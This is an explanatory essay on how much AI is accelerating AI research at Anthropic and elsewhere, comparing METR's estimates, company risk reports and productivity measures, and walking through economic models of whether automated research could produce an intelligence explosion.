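Anthropic had been publishing lower figures. Its August 2026 risk report said that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it, according to Benzinga (2026). The company was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. The private version expressed more uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it put the central estimate just below 2 and called that more likely too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this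 factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

| Source, 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Significantly faster, but less than 2x |
| Private risk report, August | Just below 2x; one indicator implies 1.97x |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5x |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |
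| METR, November | 1.9x on the AECI, about 2x overall |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the Haiku 5.5 system card's figure differs from METR's because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Opus 5.5 figure is a lower limit, so it doesn't contradict either.

The August report is harder to compare because it concerned how much slower Anthropic's research would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the present with the past. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than 2. Anthropic's August claim and METR's November estimate could therefore both have been right. Still, the public report would have led readers to think the company was well below two, which its private numbers did not support. METR suggested that "roughly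 two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about a doubling in the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

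Anthropic has since said the same, according to Rodriguez, who reports that the company states in its latest filing for the share sale that it has crossed its own threshold. It bases this on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. In August it had said it had not crossed the threshold. Companies can face legal claims for misleading investors, which gives Anthropic a strong reason not to hide this, but also encourages companies to disclose risks generously. The filing makes Anthropic's official position clear, but the facts remain less certain because METR's range still extends down to 1.3.

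How firmly one should agree depends on whether the definition requires AI to cause the entire doubling or only enough of it to bring the total speedup to a factor of two, and on which baseline it uses. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, when progress was already faster than the 2018–2024 average used in an earlier version of the policy. Doubling that faster rate would therefore more than meet the older threshold, unless Anthropic's own models were improving unusually slowly at the time.

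Anthropic had planned to have much stronger protection against theft of its models, and close monitoring of its own AI development, by the time it crossed the threshold. In the filing, the company says only that it is evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a fuller report within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, its position under the policy and new security measures.

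### Code, staff estimates and the automation index

Before METR's report, most public discussion relied on four other measures. Each says something about how AI is changing the work at Anthropic, but none measures how fast its models improve. They are listed here from most to least useful for judging acceleration:

| Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the earlier level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, which may be longer or less useful |
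| Research work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Claude models made the ratings |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | 4x in spring 2026, 12x in October | People judge this badly |
| Share of merged code that Claude writes | Over 80% in May 2026 | Can reach 100% without any speed-up |

One advantage of using the amount of code as a measure is that it can be counted. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked how much of the gain would remain after accounting for coding being only part of research. He concluded that, under every standard economic model he tried, the total output of Anthropic's researchers must have more than doubled because of coding agents alone.

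A simple version of such a model shows how eight shrinks to two or three. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and discussion, with coding having a weight *c*:

output = code^*c* × other work^(1 − *c*).

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^*c*, or 2.3 with a weight of 0.4. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises by a factor of only 1.7. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

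The automation index is the closest measure of whether AI is taking over research. It sorts Anthropic's research and development work by how much of it Claude carries out, and reports the share that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to 26% by August. Even if people no longer spent any time on that 26%, they could get through only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as much work as before. But they still supervise it, and some of it may be work that nobody would have done if Claude couldn't do it so easily. Claude models also rate the work for the index, so a change in how generously they grade would look like a change in the work.

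Staff estimates are the most dramatic figures, but they are among the weakest evidence. Anthropic reported that employees felt about four times as productive with Mythos, and said it took the number seriously and found it consistent with its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, for this to be true, Anthropic would have to be as happy with its current situation as it would be if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, writing and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely.

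By October the estimate had reached 12, about double the staff's estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers came from informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. If they tracked the pace of research, it should have roughly tripled since the spring, but nothing in the AECI suggests that it did.

The share of code that Claude writes is the least informative measure. It cannot exceed 100%, and it would reach that if Claude wrote all the code, even if engineers spent the time they saved correcting it. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after it filed to go public. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, from the same set of figures, is more useful. It rose by 50 percentage points in six months,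 to 76% in May.

### Why people speed up more than the company does

One would expect the first number, 12, to be larger than the second, 2, even if both were accurate, but part of the gap is error. In a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

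Those tools are long out of date. METR reported newer data in February 2026, with signs that developers had begun to gain from AI. But the trial had become hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and the people and tasks missing for that reason are probably the ones that gain the most. The 2025 trial is still useful as evidence of how well programmers judge their own speedup, but only to a point. They were wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of that size would reduce a claimed 12 to 8, which is still far above 2.

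The rest of the gap comes from what people are asked and what happens to the extra output. A survey by METR (2026) asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more valuable their work was, because the two can differ widely. If an engineer spends an hour making charts that would once have taken a day, but nobody would have made them before, the gain in value is small. METR warns that people find even carefully worded questions like these hard to answer accurately.

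Waiting matters too. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, with four days of human work and six days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people twelve times as fast, their part shrinks to a third of a day and the whole round takes 6.3 days. The team is then 1.6 times as fast. Now suppose that better methods supply half of all improvement in the models and growing computation supplies the other half. If computation grows no faster than before, the models improve at

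0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6 ≈ 1.3

times the old rate. A twelvefold gain for each person has become a gain of 30% for the company.

Running the same calculation backwards helps explain why METR was surprised. If the models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate and computation is not responsible, then in this example the half of progress that comes from better methods must be growing 2.8 times as fast, so research inside Anthropic must have sped up by much more than 1.9 times. That can happen if researchers run many experiments side by side instead of waiting for one to finish, which is what the interviews describe. A speed-up of this size also fits reasonably well with Kwa's estimate that researchers' output has more than doubled. The split between methods and computation is only an assumption, though, and a company whose progress depended less on growing computation would need a smaller speed-up in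 research to get the same result.

Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, now says he was seriously wrong. His forecast was close to the speedup in the example above for a company that mostly waits for its experiments. If METR is right, experiments have slowed Anthropic less than he and many others assumed.

### OpenAI and Google

METR's report covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has published more than Google about its own use of AI in research, but mostly about how many tasks agents finish and how often people have to step in, which describes uplift at best. OpenAI credits AI with a smaller part of the 2026 fall in its pretraining loss and says, according to The Indian Express, that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by 2028. None of this gives a figure comparable to METR's. The fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's Critical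 threshold is well above the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

The public evidence for Google consists mainly of isolated results. For example, AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, but that result dates from 2025 and is weak evidence of how fast Google's researchers work now.

The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are slower than Anthropic. Their released models have not shown as clear an acceleration as Anthropic's, but Anthropic's acceleration wasn't clear from its released models either. METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google DeepMind has published a similar series for them. An assessment of either company with the same access would also help explain the 1.4 that METR found across all developers. If their internal models show a doubling as well, Anthropic's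 acceleration is probably not just a recovery from a slow start.

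## Whether faster research would keep accelerating

If Anthropic's pace doubled once and stayed there, the company would make two years of progress every year. Recursive self-improvement could speed up progress much more, but only if each gain in AI shortened the time to the next one.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the size of a one-off gain. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job runs

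1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose AI makes 80% of a company's research work ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 days of unassisted work and 8 days of assisted work, so it runs 100/28, or about 3.6, times faster. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the other 20 days would remain, so the gain can never exceed five.

Better models can raise this ceiling by taking over more of the work. If they do 90% of it, the ceiling is a tenfold speedup, and at 95% it is twentyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of a model that can't do the remaining tasks would not raise the ceiling. In the paper's growth model, a 1% rise in the level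 of technology shrinks the human-only share by μ%. If μ were 0.5, doubling the technology would cut a human-only share of 20% to about 14%, and Amdahl's ceiling would rise from 5 to about 7.

The law also assumes that a project's mix of work stays the same. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they now run experiments they would once have skipped, which suggests that they replace some slow work, such as deciding which ideas to test, with work that has become quick. That can make the real gain larger than the formula's estimate.

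### A model of the feedback loop

Most of the debate uses a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it takes *A* as software efficiency, which doubles when a given capability needs half as much computation, and *I* as research input, meaning all the effort that goes into finding improvements. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *I*^λ · *A*^(−β),

where *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. If it is 0.5, twice the effort gives only 1.4 times the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, the same team progresses half as fast after each doubling of efficiency.

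With human researchers alone, the company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. Automated researchers are different because they run on the software they improve. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many of them. If they do all the research, *I* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate varies as

*A*^λ · *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β).

Suppose λ − β is 0.2. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the pace by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If λ − β is −0.2, the next doubling takes 15% more time. These differences compound, so if the first doubling takes eight months, the eleventh takes two months in the accelerating case and 32 months in the slowing one.

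In the accelerating case, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into a little over five years. Something would slow the doublings well before then, such as a limit on how efficient software can be. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists reserve "intelligence explosion" for infinite progress in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the more modest case in which progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training computation. Others use "explosion" for any AI-driven burst that compresses years of progress into months, even if the acceleration later dies out.

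Researchers usually express the condition λ > β using the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the question is whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, would at least double the algorithms' quality. If it would, *r* is at least 1.

### Returns to research

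The best-known evidence on diminishing returns to research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that steady growth took more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling chip density at the usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

But an explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so *r* was nearly 5. Chip progress stayed steady because people had to do most of the research, and their number grew slowly. Better chips didn't speed up chip design enough to change that.

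The same method works for AI. When progress is steady, the extra effort just offsets the growing difficulty, and *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives an *r* of exactly 1. Other estimates of efficiency growth give very different answers if research input still triples:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the estimate | Implied *r* |
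|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | Patel and Han, small models on public data | 0.4 |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.0 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.6 |
| 10x | Ho's own guess, including post-training | 2.1 |

Whether automated research would accelerate or slow down therefore depends on how fast pretraining and post-training improve, which is disputed. The growth of research input is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower *r*.

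Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the historical evidence on software in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson estimate that software progress would not accelerate on its own. Eth and Davidson also argue that automating AI research could set off an explosion. These claims can both be true because progress slows whenever β is above zero if the number of human researchers is fixed, but only when β is greater than λ if researchers are automated and their numbers grow with efficiency.

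*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) cites central estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The paper's co-authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

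That schedule depends heavily on the inputs. In the simple model above, the time until the pace has increased tenfold is

0.9 / ((λ − β) · *g*),

where *g* is the growth rate of efficiency at the start (about 1.1 if efficiency triples each year). With λ at 1, the answer is 1.7 years if *r* is 1.9 but almost five years if *r* is 1.2. Starting from a tenfold yearly gain would roughly halve both times.

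Ho and Whitfill are more cautious than a range of 1.2 to 1.9 suggests. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they argue that claims on this subject rest on weak data and misspecified models, and they find only suggestive evidence that returns are high enough. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, nonetheless gives about a 60% chance in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. A forum post introducing the paper puts the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%. Both figures are judgements that assume full automation, and they don't include the chance that it happens.

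### Chips as the limit on experiments

The simple model treats research input as a single quantity, but AI research needs both people or agents to think of experiments and chips to run them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with ten cars gains almost nothing from a thousandth driver, so σ is close to zero for cars and drivers. σ is high when a builder can dig a trench with either more labourers or a bigger digger.

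Economists often combine the two inputs like this:

effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*K* is computation for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or automated, and the two have equal weight. If AI multiplies *L* by 1,000 while *K* stays the same, research effort rises about 330-fold when σ is 2.58, 32-fold when σ is 1 (where the formula becomes the product of the square roots of *K* and *L*), and just under twofold when σ is 0.5.

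In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If the companies responded by using far more computation per employee, that suggests computation can replace employees. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

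They then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the frontier model, which require more computation as that model grows. So they measured computation by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, a value the theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

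These two results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips eventually caps research effort, no matter how many automated researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that discoveries become easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

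Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research computation, so they assumed that it was a third of training computation at every company in every year. That assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

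The strongest reply to the compute objection is that better researchers learn more from the same chips. If a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run gives a reliable forecast, the computation for one frontier run is enough for a thousand useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold this ratio fixed. Automated researchers who could forecast equally well from runs ten times smaller could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that more research could improve such forecasts, but this may be hard. Forecasts for the Delphi models missed by amounts comparable to the benefit of doubling the computation, and several promising optimizers lost most of their advantage as models grew.

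Chan and colleagues also suggest that, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, having many more might speed it up a lot. But researchers can be essential today even if adding a vast number of them would help little. With σ at 0.5 in the formula above, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort to 18% of its old level, but multiplying labour by ten raises effort by only 82%.

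A company could test this directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of people. They also suggest just asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both, which would be cheaper still. The managers would be relying on the same kind of self-assessment that has misled programmers about their own speed, but even rough answers would improve on a σ estimated from 27 data points.

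Training time is another limit. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so a company that trained every model from scratch, one after another, could finish only about four generations a year. More efficient training would shorten the runs, and the company could also keep improving one model through post-training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

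The loop may also stall because AI improves only some parts of model building. Suppose training spends equal computation on two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, total efficiency would only double, which is Amdahl's law again. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts" that fade as the unimproved part comes to take up most of the computation. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises code to a robot helping to pick apples, which may quickly clear the low branches but be unable to reach the rest.

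Better models also bring in revenue, which developers can spend on chips and data to train still better models. This loop could relieve a compute bottleneck, but only as fast as data centres can be built, and protests can stop their construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

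### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all the research, so research effort rises more slowly than software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much more slowly, using points on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI. On past trends, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, or raises it by roughly 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

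The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that they were four times as productive with AI. Even taken at face value, that estimate implies a productivity gain of 9% per point, so doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

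The conclusion depends a lot on *r*. If *r* were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would drop to about 8% per point and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But the 9% is probably too high, because it applies an optimistic survey answer about people's own productivity to the whole research effort, including experiments that still have to wait for chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the figure from spending. They multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by 0.15 to 0.3 to get the gain per ECI point. To reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. If a researcher costs $1 million a year,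 or about $4,000 per working day, $600 is 13% of the combined cost of the researcher and the agents, before counting any chips for experiments. The average may be well above the median if a few people run large numbers of agents, and the factor of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from research published in 2023. Still, the chart suggests that OpenAI's share was some way below half in August and rising quickly.

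Naam's figures on everyday work at OpenAI support a similar conclusion. If agents there are improving as slowly as he finds, an extra ECI point adds less to real research than it seems to, and the self-improvement loop is weaker.

Despite its title, the September paper by Chan and colleagues agrees that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold. It focuses more on what would follow full automation. It estimates that if expert-level AI researchers cost no more to run than today's systems, one company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now. The paper's author list shows that prominent academics and people at rival companies take an explosion seriously, but the paper provides little independent confirmation because Eth and Davidson are among its authors and it relies largely on existing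 estimates.

METR's November report on Anthropic gives new evidence of how strong the loop is now. The pace doubled, but Anthropic was also hiring and spending more on AI agents, so the doubling alone does not show that the loop is self-sustaining. METR's figures do allow a rough estimate of how much AI adds. If the old pace was 1, METR's estimates put the new pace at 2 with AI's growing contribution and 1.2 without it. If, as before, growing computation supplies 0.5 of each, better methods contribute 1.5 with AI and 0.7 without it, so AI has made methods improve about 2.1 times as fast.

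If the pace of research rises in proportion to effort, the speed-up works out to about 5% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If λ is 0.5, effort must have risen 4.6-fold to produce the same speed-up, or 10% per point. Both figures are below 15%. They should be even lower, because METR's estimate also covers newer Anthropic models that scored higher than Opus 4.8, which spreads the speed-up over more points. By this calculation, the November evidence supports the September conclusion about the average return.

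However, the latest ECI points matter more than the average, and they may speed up research more than earlier ones did. If the whole speed-up came with the last eight points, the estimates would rise to 10%, which is below the threshold, and 21%, which is above it. The staff's own productivity estimates rose from 4x to 12x. That rise would meet the threshold by itself if the models gained no more than about seven ECI points in between, but the staff's estimates are very rough. The November report therefore makes it more plausible that the loop is close to sustaining itself, but doesn't show that it does.

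### Dated forecasts

Some forecasts are only about when AI could do the research. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". That outcome depends mainly on whether research judgement improves along with engineering skill. His forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion, since a system might build its successor no faster than people would, or might face steeply diminishing returns afterwards.

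OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is less demanding in one respect, because people would still supervise the system. To meet it, the company's agents would have to progress from well-defined tasks to whole research projects, and in October they still needed human help with about two thirds of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. These depend on recent trends continuing and on success on test tasks carrying over to messier work, which the shadow evaluations and Naam's figures give reason to doubt.

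Forecasts of acceleration depend on more assumptions. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, recursive self-improvement produces superintelligence in 2027. For that to happen so soon, automated research labour would have to make up for a shortage of chips, so the forecast depends heavily on σ. Pachocki's suggestion that there could be a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining in 2027 similarly assumes that testing new ideas won't take much more computation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert in a study that METR published in August 2025 gave a 20% chance that effective computation would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. Anthropic's estimated speed-up of 1.9 is well short of three, but it came more than two years before the deadline,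 so those odds now look low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence, a broader achievement, to take much longer. In the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI that succeeded at AI research would also have to succeed at work where feedback is slow and data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. If so, AI could build its own successors by 2028 and still take many more years to meet the panel's definition.
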